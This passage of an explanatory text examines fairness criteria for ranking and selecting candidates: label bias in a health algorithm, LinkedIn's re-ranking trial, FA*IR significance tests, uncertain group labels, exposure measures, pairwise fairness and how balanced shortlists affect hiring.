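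The effect can be large. The care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied looked fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained on, but favoured white patients when judged by illness. Among the 5% of patients with the highest risk scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059.

The researchers simulated a correction at the 97th percentile, the programme's automatic cut-off, to measure the effect on admission. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally healthy in both groups. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

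This is a much bigger change than the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% that the researchers got by retraining models on a different label. The simulation used patients' actual numbers of chronic conditions, which a real algorithm would have to predict from the previous year's insurance claims. The 46.5% figure therefore measures the bias in the original list rather than predicting what a better algorithm would achieve. It is also not strictly a test of equal opportunity, because Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients at the cut-off and not the share of sick patients in each group who got in.

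The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then trained the algorithm on an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the predictors or the training method.

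Finding a bad label may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the same case, using records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. The method compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible labels, and the study reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased one. However, the hospital already had a better label in its records, while an employer whose only measure of performance is a supervisor's rating has nothing to compare it with. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring algorithms often learn from such ratings or from past hiring decisions.

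### Ranking candidates by their probability of being qualified

A selector often has only an estimated probability that each candidate is qualified, and these estimates are more informative for some groups than for others. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) gives the example of a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. A model gives 1,000 of the 10,000 majority applicants a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each a 10% chance. If admissions staff read the files in order of probability, they will find about 900 qualified students, more than enough to fill the class, before they reach any minority applicants. About 200 of the minority applicants are also qualified, but none will be admitted.

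Those totals come from adding up probabilities. Two thousand applicants with a 10% chance each make 200 expected qualified people, even though nobody can say which 200. Rastogi and Joachims use this fact to restate equal opportunity. For any prefix of the ranking, meaning its first i positions, they calculate

expected share found = sum of the probabilities of a group's members in the prefix ÷ sum of the probabilities of all its members,

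and they require this share to be the same for both groups at every i. The requirement covers every prefix because nobody knows in advance how far down the list a reviewer will read. Exact equality is impossible with whole people, so they allow a small gap.

A simple procedure keeps the gap small. It sorts each group by probability, then fills the positions one at a time. At each step it compares the best remaining candidate from each group and adds whichever leaves the two shares closer together.

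Rastogi and Joachims illustrate it with 25 candidates for a medical trial. Seventeen have insurance and detailed test results, and eight have neither. Each group contains four eligible people in expectation. The best insured candidate has a probability of 0.9 and the best uninsured one 0.6. Placing the insured candidate first would open a gap of 0.9/4, or 22.5 percentage points, while placing the uninsured one first opens a gap of 15 points, so the uninsured candidate goes first. An insured candidate comes second, which cuts the gap to 7.5 points. After four steps the list has two people from each group:

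| Method for choosing the first four | Expected share of eligible insured found | Expected share of eligible uninsured found | Expected number of eligible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 83% | 0% | 3.3 |
| Demographic parity | 65% | 15% | 3.2 |
| Equal expected shares | 45% | 30% | 3.0 |

The method assumes that a person will check each candidate and reject the unqualified ones. In the running example, suppose the employer's model identifies A's 30 qualified applicants with certainty but gives every applicant from B a 25% chance of being qualified. If the employer hired the first 20 people on the list without checking, the closest it could come to equal shares would be 9 people from A and 11 from B, and about 8 of those 11 would be unable to do the job. If it interviews people first, it can find 15 qualified applicants by interviewing 15 people from A and about 5 by interviewing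 20 from B. It then hires 15 and 5, the same split as before, but needs 35 interviews instead of 20.

By the same arithmetic, the college in the example would read about 1,300 files to fill its 500 places, compared with about 560 if it read them in order of probability. That is still far fewer than 12,000, and about 84 of the places would go to minority students.

Rastogi and Joachims tested the procedure on US census records from 2018, counting people as qualified if their income was above $50,000. They ranked people in Alabama by estimated probability and checked the rankings against actual incomes. The gap between Black and white people's shares stayed close to zero throughout the list, and the ranking identified high earners almost as well as the usual one.

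That test had correct outcomes to check against, which a selector may lack. The method assumes that probabilities are accurate on average within each group, so that a quarter of the people given a 25% chance are qualified. Biased labels can break this assumption. If they lower every probability in B by the same proportion, the shares and the ranking stay the same. But if they mainly hide qualified people whom the model places low in B, B's probabilities may add up to six when ten members are qualified. Finding three of them then counts as half of B's total when it is really 30%, and B gets too few places. Rastogi and Joachims also assume that reviewers judge every candidate correctly. The care programme, where doctors reviewed patients before enrolment, gives some reason to doubt this. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that random enrolment among patients with similar risk scores would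 have made the programme 18.3% Black. The doctors' choices made it 19.2% Black, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have made it 26.9% Black.

Even so, the method partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. An employer has no outcome data on candidates it never reviews, so a model that ranks an unfamiliar group low never learns more about it. Ranking some of the group's members higher produces new assessments for the model to learn from. As the model's probabilities for the group become more informative, the employer needs fewer extra interviews.

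## Representation constraints on the top of a ranking

A representation constraint applies a fairness criterion in a ranking program by setting a lower or upper limit on how many members of a group appear among the first k candidates. If the employer in the running example must take at least 8 people from B, the program takes the 8 highest scorers from B and the 12 highest from A. Selecting by score alone would give 3 from B and 17 from A.

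One limit on all 20 places leaves the order open. The program could put B's eight people in positions 13 to 20, where a recruiter who stopped reading after ten names would see none of them. Designers therefore often set limits for every prefix:

lower limit at i ≤ group members in the first i positions ≤ upper limit at i, for every i from 1 to k.

These limits usually come from a target share. For the first i positions, Geyik and colleagues multiply the share by i, then round down for the lower limit and up for the upper one. With a target of 40% for B, the first three positions must hold one or two people from B (40% of 3 is 1.2), and the first five must hold exactly two. An employer that hires all 20 people on the list needs only the limit at position 20.

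### What the target share stands for

The same procedure can be used for either criterion, depending on the target share. A target of 40%, B's share of the applicants, gives B the eight places that demographic parity requires. A target of 25%, B's share of the qualified applicants, gives B the five places that equal opportunity requires if everyone selected is qualified.

| Prefix | Lower limit for B, 40% target | Lower limit for B, 25% target |
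|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 2 | 1 |
| First 10 | 4 | 2 |
| First 15 | 6 | 3 |
| First 20 | 8 | 5 |

Otherwise a 25% target may satisfy only Thorndike's rule. With the less accurate score for B, for example, equal opportunity required seven places for B, a target of 35%. The constraint contains no information about who is qualified, so whoever sets the target has to supply it.

Some representation targets come from law or policy and match neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity. *FA*IR* mentions a US goal that 12% of workers in federal agencies be people with disabilities, and a Spanish rule that women make up at least 40% of political candidates in larger voting districts.

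### Finding the best list within the limits

Many rankings can satisfy the same limits, and the selector wants the best of them. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, state this as an optimisation problem. Each candidate has a value in each position, and the task is to find the ranking with the highest total value among those that satisfy every limit. They assume that a better candidate is worth at least as much as a worse one in any position, that any candidate is worth at least as much in a higher position as in a lower one, and that placing the better of two candidates above the other never reduces the total.

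The difficulty of finding the best ranking depends mainly on whether the groups overlap. If each candidate belongs to only one group, an algorithm can find the best ranking efficiently, even with both lower and upper limits at every prefix. With upper limits alone, it is optimal to fill the positions from the top, each time taking the most valuable remaining candidate who does not break a limit.

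When candidates can belong to three or more of the constrained groups, such as women, people over 50 and people with disabilities, checking whether a valid ranking exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time. The problem remains hard even if small violations are allowed. Celis and colleagues prove that it is also hard to distinguish cases where a valid ranking exists from cases where every ranking exceeds some limit by a given factor, such as two or ten.

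They do offer a fast approximate method for upper limits, which works if there are always plenty of candidates who fit the next position. It may place up to twice the permitted number of a group's members in the top part of the ranking. It guarantees only a fraction of the best possible value, which is one fifth if each candidate belongs to at most three groups, though they expect it to do better in practice. Their examples are mostly web pages and images, and they warn that ranking people needs further thought because two people of equal value can have different chances of a high position.

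### LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithm

The method LinkedIn put into service, which Geyik and colleagues call DetGreedy, builds the list one position at a time. For each position it does the following:

1. It checks whether any group would fall below its lower limit if it did not get this position. If so, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from such a group.
2. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its upper limit.

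Suppose A's best applicants score 98, 97, 95 and 94, and B's best score 93 and 88. By score alone, the first five would be four people from A followed by one from B. With targets of 60% for A and 40% for B, the algorithm proceeds like this:

| Position | Lower limit for B | Members of B so far | Candidate added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A, 98 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | A, 97 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | B, 93 (required) |
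| 4 | 1 | 1 | A, 95 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | B, 88 (required) |

If B's remaining applicants keep scoring below A's, the pattern repeats every five positions and B ends with eight of the 20 places. A 25% target would change the first five much less, moving the person from B up from fifth to fourth.

With two groups, a minimum for B is equivalent to a maximum for A. The algorithm then works exactly like the simple method that Celis and colleagues proved gives the highest total value possible within the limits.

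With four or more groups, the algorithm can reach a position where every choice breaks a limit. Suppose groups 1 and 2 have targets of 40% each, groups 3 and 4 have targets of 10% each, and the two highest scorers come from groups 3 and 4. Every group's lower limit is zero at positions 1 and 2, so the algorithm places those two people there. At position 3, the lower limits for groups 1 and 2 both rise to one (40% of 3, rounded down). Only one position is available, so at least one of these groups falls below its limit.

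A valid list existed, but the algorithm missed it because it did not consider later positions. Geyik and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with three groups or fewer, provided that each group has enough candidates. They also give a slower alternative, DetConstSort, that never fails in this way. It reserves a place whenever a group's lower limit rises, then moves high scorers as far up the list as it can without pushing anyone past the position by which their group's lower limit requires them. In the four-group example, it puts one of the two high scorers first and gives positions 2 and 3 to groups 1 and 2.

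"Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search" compares DetGreedy with other re-ranking methods on a million simulated rankings for each number of groups from two to ten. DetGreedy kept the order closest to the scores, but it broke the minimum limits on group representation more often as the number of groups grew. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy because it wanted to balance only gender and the method was simpler to build.

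### Skew and the LinkedIn trial

To measure how far a list is from its target, Geyik and colleagues define the skew of a group at position k:

skew = ln(group's share of the first k ÷ group's target share).

A skew of zero means the group has exactly its target share, and a negative skew means it has less. Because skew is a logarithm, half the target share and twice the target share give skews of equal size and opposite sign. When the employer ranks by score alone, B has 15% of the places. Its skew is −0.98 against a 40% target and −0.51 against a 25% target.

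In the LinkedIn paper's example of a list where men have half their target share, men's skew is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The paper gives about −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm. This error makes the trial results below slightly ambiguous, because they may use either logarithm.

LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of users of its recruiter search. A random half saw results re-ranked by DetGreedy, and the other half saw candidates in order of a score designed to predict successful hires. DetGreedy's target for each search was the gender make-up of all members who met the recruiter's criteria.

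| Measure | Score order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-off gender in the first 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | baseline | within 1% |
| Messages accepted by candidates | baseline | within 1% |

A search counted as representative if every gender met its lower limit at every prefix. The near threefold rise is unsurprising, since the algorithm enforces those same limits. Before re-ranking, the worse-off gender typically had about 77% of its target share if the skew figures are natural logarithms, or about 55% if they are base-10 logarithms. After re-ranking, it had at least 97% in either case.

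The business results are more informative because nothing in the algorithm guaranteed them. Neither message count showed a statistically significant change, and LinkedIn extended the method to all users of the product. But a candidate's positive reply comes well before a hire, and the published results do not cover hires or the gender of the people recruiters contacted.

Geyik and colleagues describe LinkedIn's target as a form of equal opportunity because they treat every member who meets the search criteria as qualified. On that assumption, equal opportunity and demographic parity require the same thing within the pool of retrieved members. If some of those members list the right skills but could not do the job, the system provides only demographic parity within the pool.

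### Allowing for chance

LinkedIn's limits treat any shortfall of a whole person as a breach. Yet even a lottery among the employer's 100 applicants would often give B fewer than eight of the 20 places. *FA*IR* therefore sets a lower limit that allows for luck. It compares the list with one in which a biased coin decides the group for each position, choosing B with a probability equal to the target share p. The chance of getting x or fewer members of B in the first i positions is then a binomial probability:

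P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(i, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁱ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to x.

Here C(i, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of i. A prefix fails if this probability is no higher than a chosen significance level, which the paper sets at 10%. For a 40% target and 20 places, the results are:

| Members of B | Chance of that many or fewer | Result at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6% | Fails |
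| 4 | 5.1% | Fails |
| 5 | 12.6% | Passes |
| 8 | 59.6% | Passes |

The minimum is therefore five. The test accepts both the parity split of 12 and 8 and the equal-opportunity split of 15 and 5, but rejects the original split of 17 and 3.

The order can still matter, because the test applies to every prefix. At the 10% level, B's five members must appear by positions 5, 9, 12, 15 and 18. A list with them at positions 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 fails at position 15, where it has three members of B but needs four.

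The paper applies the same limits to real searches from January 2017 on XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. The first ten results for "economist" included one woman, in first place, and those for "copywriter" included one, in seventh. With a 40% target, the copywriter list fails at position 5 and the economist list at position 9. Both lists were more balanced further down, with women making up 27% of the first 40 results.

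Testing 20 prefixes gives a fair list 20 chances to fail. With a 40% target, a list generated by the coin tosses would fail at one or more prefixes about 18% of the time, rather than the intended 10%. Because the prefixes share most of their candidates, standard corrections for independent tests would be too lenient on unfair lists. *FA*IR* instead calculates the overall chance of failure and lowers the significance level of each test until that chance is acceptable. In the running example, a level of about 5% per test reduces the overall chance to 9.8%. The minimum number of people from B in the top 20 then drops from five to four, so the original list, which has three, still fails.

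The paper also turns the test into a ranking algorithm, which takes the best remaining candidate from B whenever the minimum requires one, and otherwise the best remaining candidate from either group. For the employer, this would raise B's places from three to four. A minimum of four is a weak standard if the employer uses it every year. Four places a year for five years is 20 out of 100, and the coin would produce a total that low less than once in 50,000 times. An employer that wants to meet its target over time should therefore test its combined results as well as each list.

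A failed test shows only that the list would be unusual if group membership had nothing to do with selection. The cause could be a biased score or unequal base rates between the groups.

### Small pools

The coin has the same chance of choosing B every time, but in a real pool that chance changes as people are selected. If eight of the first ten people selected came from B, only 32 of the remaining 90 applicants would be from B, and its chance of the next place in a lottery would drop from 40% to 36%. *hyperFA*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin with draws from the actual pool, in which nobody can be drawn twice, so the number of people from B follows a hypergeometric distribution.

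Because each draw partly offsets the ones before it, the results vary less and the test is stricter. In the running example, a lottery would give B five or fewer places 9.95% of the time, just under the 10% level. The equal-opportunity split of 15 and 5 therefore fails a single test of the full list, although it passed the binomial test.

| Model of chance | Minimum for B, 10% level at position 20 | Minimum for B after correcting for all 20 prefixes |
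|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 5 | 4 |
| Draws from the pool | 6 | 5 |

The correction uses a simulation that shuffles the pool many times and records how unusual each shuffled list looks at its worst prefix. It then sets the threshold so that only 10% of these random lists fail. With this threshold, the equal-opportunity split can pass again if B's five members appear early enough.

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues note that the two models start to diverge when the selector takes more than about a tenth of the pool. The choice between them hardly matters for a recruiter who views 25 profiles out of thousands, but it does for an employer who hires 20 people out of 100. It also affects whether a test detects imbalance at the bottom of a list. In one group of students at an elite university, all the women appeared in roughly the top 70% of a ranking by grades, which left only men below. The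 pool-based test flagged this ranking, but the binomial test did not. The newer, pool-based test handles only two groups, and its basic version assumes a target equal to the group's share of the pool. A weighted version allows other targets at the top of the list, but these move back towards the group's share of the pool further down.

### Overlapping groups

Real applicants belong to several groups at once, so the hardness results of Celis and colleagues apply. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* shows that the problem can be hard even when the selector ignores order and only needs a set of k people that meets the limits. If many candidates tie at the cut-off and the number of groups is large, checking whether some way of breaking the ties satisfies all the limits is NP-hard. Even for a small fixed k, a moderate number of groups can leave little room for a method faster than trying every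 possible set.

The same 2026 paper gives a way around this when there are few groups. Two tied candidates who belong to exactly the same groups are interchangeable under the limits, so a program only has to decide how many people to take from each combination of groups. Three overlapping groups, such as B, women and people with disabilities, produce eight combinations. There are 888,030 ways to divide 20 places among them, few enough for a computer to check quickly, whereas there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 people out of 100. The computation is therefore manageable for an ordinary employer with a handful of groups. The limits may still be impossible to meet together, for example if they require more women with disabilities than have applied.

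The paper mainly proposes changing the scoring formula instead of re-ranking people afterwards. In its example, a college weights school grades and SAT scores equally and admits 500 students, of whom 150 are women and 30 are Black. The college wants at least 200 women and 50 Black students. A program looks for the smallest change in the weights that meets both minimums, and might arrive at 54% for grades and 46% for the SAT. The same formula then scores every applicant, which the paper suggests may carry less legal risk. However, there may be no acceptable weights that meet both minimums, and the weights depend on one year's applicants.

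Selectors may also need to combine several rankings, such as one from each member of a hiring panel. In *Fairness in Aggregation*, Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) look for the combined list that moves candidates the fewest total positions from where the panel members put them. For groups that do not overlap, they give the first efficient algorithm that finds the best top-k list under group limits. These limits apply to the first k as a whole, not to every prefix. For a full ranking of all the candidates, their method guarantees a total no more than twice the minimum, improving on the previous guarantee of three times.

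### When group labels are uncertain

All these methods require data on each candidate's group membership. Employers often lack that information, because applicants have not given it or the law restricts collecting it. Some systems infer it from names or photographs, and LinkedIn based its target shares on counts of members' inferred gender.

Wrong guesses about who belongs to a group can use up places meant for its members. Suppose the employer wants eight people from B, but its software labels three of A's top scorers as members of B. The software counts those three towards the eight and selects only five people who belong to B, while its records show perfect parity.

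*When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) measured the effect with DetConstSort, LinkedIn's alternative algorithm, on ranked lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 horse riders. For each list, it compared the original order, a re-ranking based on the best available labels, and re-rankings based on labels guessed by software. In the best available labels, gender was self-reported, but race was judged by workers from photographs, so it recorded how people looked to others.

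On the chess list, inferred labels removed much of the benefit of re-ranking, and one set of labels made the list less balanced than the original. Software had labelled some high-scoring men as women, so the algorithm gave actual women less of a boost. Among the riders, Hispanic men were not under-represented in the original order but became so after re-ranking. The usual measure of ranking quality barely changed in any of these cases, so an operator who watched only that measure would miss the problem. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels unless they are extremely accurate.

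Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, assume that the selector knows each candidate's probability of belonging to each group. Their method limits the expected number of group members in a prefix, so four candidates who each have a 50% chance of belonging to B count as two members of B.

When group labels are uncertain, such limits can hold only approximately. If every candidate is equally likely to come from either group, the first two will both come from the same group half the time, whatever the ranking. The method therefore allows a margin at each prefix. As a proportion of the limit, this margin halves when the prefix becomes four times as long, ignoring logarithmic factors. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can do much better. Uncertain labels thus weaken the limits most at the top of the list, which would supply a shortlist of five or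 ten people.

In one simulation, 40% of the candidates labelled as minority members and 10% of those labelled as majority members had the wrong label. On a scale where 1 means equally balanced prefixes, ranking without constraints scored about 0.75. Under strict limits, existing methods that treated the labels as correct scored 0.68 or less, while the new method scored about 0.81.

This damage does not always occur. When Mehrotra and Vishnoi aimed for equal numbers from four groups in the chess data, every method they tested improved on the unconstrained ranking. Their own method did best, at about 0.67, even though the probabilities it relied on were poor. Of the players to whom the software gave more than a 75% chance of being non-white men, only 31% had that label in the data.

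Ghosh and colleagues object that a method based on probabilities is fair only on average over many rankings, which may be unacceptable when a single list decides who gets a job. They suggest asking people for their group membership instead, and choosing carefully which categories to offer. Whether to use self-described or perceived membership depends on the purpose. Airbnb, for example, uses perceived race to study discrimination by hosts, because hosts react to how a guest appears. If people are unwilling to give this information, Ghosh and colleagues think the designers should ask whether an algorithm should rank them at all.

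## Position in the list, exposure and the recruiter's choice

LinkedIn's limits stop a program from putting all of B's members at the bottom of the list. They can still leave B lower on average, because the program may add someone from B only when a limit forces it to. Researchers measure the difference this makes as exposure, the attention a candidate can expect from their position. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use a formula that is common in the evaluation of search engines. With base-2 logarithms it is

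exposure at position j = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + j).

The first candidate has an exposure of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the fourth 0.43. After that the decline is slow, to 0.29 at position 10 and 0.23 at position 20. A group's exposure is the average over its members, so two lists of the same four people can treat the groups quite differently:

| Order | A's average exposure | B's average exposure | B's as a share of A's |
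|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.82 | 0.47 | 57% |
| A, B, B, A | 0.72 | 0.57 | 79% |

The employer's list of 12 people from A and 8 from B shows the same effect. If B's eight fill positions 13 to 20, their average exposure is 57% of A's. If the list follows LinkedIn's limits with a 40% target, and B's scores are always lower, the eight take positions 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, 15, 18 and 20, and their average exposure rises to 81% of A's. Both lists satisfy demographic parity.

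The formula is a convention, and real readers may behave differently. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) report that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, viewed an average of 106 CVs per job and contacted about 23 people. Singh and Joachims allow a selector to replace the formula with measured rates of attention. If a reader gives full attention to each of the first k candidates and none to the rest, a group's average exposure equals its selection rate, so equal exposure means demographic parity.

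### Three ways to divide exposure

Singh and Joachims consider three conditions. Two of them use merit, which here means the probability that an employer would find the candidate relevant.

- **Equal exposure:** both groups have the same average exposure.
- **Exposure in proportion to merit:** average exposure divided by average merit is the same for both groups.
- **Clicks in proportion to merit:** the average click rate divided by average merit is the same for both groups. A candidate's click rate is their exposure multiplied by their merit.

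The paper calls the second condition "disparate treatment" and the third "disparate impact", but these terms have different meanings in US law.

Suppose everyone in A has a merit of 0.6 and everyone in B has a merit of 0.4, so that A's merit is 1.5 times B's. The conditions then lead to these ratios:

| Condition | A's exposure ÷ B's | A's clicks ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 1 | 1.5 |
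| Exposure in proportion to merit | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Clicks in proportion to merit | 1 | 1.5 |

Merit counts twice under the second condition, because A's members appear higher in the list and employers click on them more often when they see them. The third condition removes this double advantage. In this example it has the same effect as equal exposure, since dividing a click rate by merit leaves only exposure. The two differ when merit varies within a group, because a group then gets more clicks if its best members hold its highest positions. Singh and Joachims compared the conditions on news articles from two sources. Ranking quality fell least when exposure was proportional to merit and most when exposure was equal.

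The main example in Singh and Joachims's paper has three men and three women applying for a software engineering job. Merit falls in steps of 0.01 from the first man to the last woman, so ranking by merit puts the men first. The paper prints two different sets of merit values, but its results fit a third, from 0.82 down to 0.77. The men's average merit is only about 4% higher than the women's, but their average exposure is 82% higher, at 0.71 against 0.39. The women therefore get 45% less exposure than the men, although the paper gives the figure as 30%. Singh and Joachims add that the small gap in merit could itself come from 3% of employers being biased against women.

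Discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, measures the quality of a ranking by multiplying each applicant's merit by their exposure and adding up the results. In this example, equal exposure lowers DCG from 3.8193 to 3.8031 (using natural logarithms), a loss of 0.4%. The loss is small because the applicants have nearly equal merit. If the women's merit were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would produce the same rankings, but DCG would fall by 21%.

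Exposure in proportion to merit avoids that loss but is sometimes impossible. Putting all three men first gives them 1.82 times the women's exposure, the most any order can give them. If the men's average merit were twice the women's, every ranking would give the women more than their proportional share. Both merit-based conditions also depend on accurate estimates of merit, so they have the same weakness as equal opportunity when the label is wrong.

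### Why the rankings are random

No fixed order of two people from A and two from B gives the groups equal exposure. The group with first place gets more exposure, even if its other member comes last. The employer can equalise exposure only by using more than one order, for example showing A, B, B, A to half of its recruiters and B, A, A, B to the other half. Each group's average exposure is then 0.64.

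Singh and Joachims turn this idea into a general method that avoids searching through every possible order, which quickly becomes impractical as the list grows.

1. The program sets up a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each position. Each entry is the probability of that candidate appearing in that position, so every row and every column must add up to 1.
2. It finds the probabilities that give the highest expected DCG while meeting the chosen fairness condition. Both are linear in the probabilities, so standard software can solve the problem efficiently.
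3. It breaks the table down into a set of ordinary rankings, each with its own probability. A mathematical result guarantees that this is always possible, with at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings for N candidates.
4. It draws one of these rankings at random and shows it to the user.

For the six applicants, equal exposure requires a mixture of just two rankings.

Like Mehrotra and Vishnoi's limits, the fairness condition holds only on average over many rankings, so a recruiter who sees just one may get a list that favours one group. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that a recruiter who repeats a search sees the same list. This is convenient for the recruiter, but repeating the search then does nothing to even out the exposure.

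Equal exposure between groups can also leave large differences within them. In the mixture of A, B, B, A and B, A, A, B, the higher-ranked member of each group has an average exposure of 0.82 and the lower-ranked member 0.47, however close their merit. Singh and Joachims note that their method can treat every candidate as a group of one, which makes exposure in proportion to merit a rule about individuals. Clicks in proportion to merit would require the same exposure for everyone, and therefore a completely random order.

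### Comparing candidates in pairs

Exposure shows how much attention each group gets, but it does not show whether the ranking puts the right people first. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, check this by taking candidates two at a time. For pairs in which the better candidate comes from A and the worse one from B, they define

accuracy(A over B) = P(the ranking puts the better candidate higher | the better is from A, the worse is from B).

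Pairwise equal opportunity requires a ranking to be equally accurate for pairs with one candidate from each group, whether the better candidate comes from A or B. The full version also requires the same accuracy for pairs within each group.

Take a ranking of eight people, four from each group, with two qualified people in each:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
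| Group | A | A | A | B | A | B | B | B |
| Qualified | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The ranking places both of A's qualified members above both of B's unqualified members, so accuracy(A over B) is 100%. Of the four pairs that match a qualified person from B with an unqualified person from A, it orders only one correctly, the pair at positions 4 and 5, so accuracy(B over A) is 25%. The mistakes all hurt qualified people from B, which comparing average exposure could not show.

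The measure needs no cut-off and no assumption about how far a recruiter reads. It also works for traits that do not divide people into groups, such as age. The ranking must then be equally accurate whether the older or the younger of two candidates is better. Narasimhan and colleagues also define a version of demographic parity, in which a random member of A and a random member of B are equally likely to rank higher. That version ignores merit, and they suggest it for cases where nobody can reliably compare candidates across groups.

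When the records show only whether each person is qualified, a ranking can satisfy pairwise equal opportunity and still give every place to one group. Suppose the employer in the running example ranks all 30 qualified applicants from A first, then the 10 qualified applicants from B, then everyone else. Every qualified applicant is above every unqualified one, so accuracy is 100% in both directions, but all 20 places go to applicants from A. The measure leaves out pairs in which both people are qualified, and the order within those pairs decides who gets a place here.

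### Exposure within the top k

Measuring exposure over the whole ranking can also miss what happens at the top. Suppose B's 40 applicants fill positions 21 to 60 in a ranking of all 100. None of them gets one of the 20 places, but B's average exposure is still 85% of A's. Under the formula, exposure falls so slowly with position that about two-thirds of it lies beyond position 20, where it does not help an applicant.

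Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, combine exposure with a cut-off. They count exposure only for members of a group who are in the first k, then divide by the size of the whole group. This is the same as

top-k exposure = selection rate × average exposure of the group's selected members.

The result is zero for B's applicants at positions 21 to 60. When selection rates are equal, as in the lists of 12 and 8, any gap comes entirely from the order.

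A weakness of the product is that good positions can make up for having fewer places on the list. If the first five people on the employer's list came from B and the other 15 from A, B would have 8% more top-20 exposure per applicant than A, but its selection rate would be 12.5%, half of A's 25%. That might be acceptable if a recruiter reads only the first few names, but not if the employer hires all 20.

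Zhang and colleagues add the criterion to the ranking model's training as a penalty for unequal top-k exposure. Unlike most of the re-ranking methods described above, the trained model does not need each new candidate's group as input. In their tests, it usually produced better rankings than earlier methods at the same level of inequality. However, they tested it on film ratings, with groups such as horror films and all other films. They also calculated exposure from the model's scores instead of the positions themselves. It is unknown how well the method would work for job applicants.

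### When a balanced shortlist changes little

Exposure matters to candidates because it may lead to a job, but LinkedIn's trial did not track whether they were hired. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2023), in *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints*, show why a balanced shortlist can have little effect on hiring even if the manager is unbiased. In their simplest case, three women and seven men apply for one job, and the distribution of ability is the same in both groups. An algorithm shortlists the best woman and the best man, and a manager hires one of them.

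If the algorithm and the manager both judge people only by years of experience, the manager will choose the best of all ten applicants. That person is a woman 30% of the time, the same as without the shortlist rule. If the algorithm instead looks at experience and the manager looks at college grades, and the two are unrelated, the woman's chance is 50%. She has probably beaten fewer rivals on experience than the man on the shortlist, but that has no bearing on her grades. Halfway between these extremes, her chance in the model is about 42%. Her chance also rises with the number of applicants, unless the two judgements agree completely, because the best woman and the best man in a large pool are likely to be closer together.

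Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, estimated the size of the effect from records of 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict which applicants passed the first screening and another to predict which of those the hiring manager took further. The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.43. They then simulated shortlists with equal numbers of women and men for jobs where women were a minority of applicants:

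| Type of job | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Customer service and account management | 38% | 50% | 47% |

The rule still helped, and across all jobs about half of the gain on the shortlist remained after the manager's decision. But the fall from 50% to 41% would look like prejudice to anyone who saw only those numbers, even though the simulation assumes that the manager has none. The estimates are uncertain because both models use the same résumés, while a manager's decision also depends on an interview. The real correlation may therefore be lower, which would make the rule more effective.

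Requiring equal numbers of women and men is stricter than demographic parity, which would make women 31% of the shortlist. In another simulation, imposing demographic parity slightly reduced women's share of hires, because women at these companies already passed the first screening at a higher rate than men.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose choosing a shortlist on which the women and men are about equally likely to appeal to the manager. Of the seven methods they compared, this one produced the highest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality. But they had no data on how well people performed after being hired and had to generate the quality scores artificially. Managers may also resist, since many expect a screening tool to reproduce their own judgement.

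*Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. The Rooney Rule requires American football teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a head coaching job. In the paper's model, equal representation at interview does not lead to equal representation among hires, and in some conditions a firm interviews more people from the disadvantaged group but hires fewer of them.

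### What recruiters and managers do

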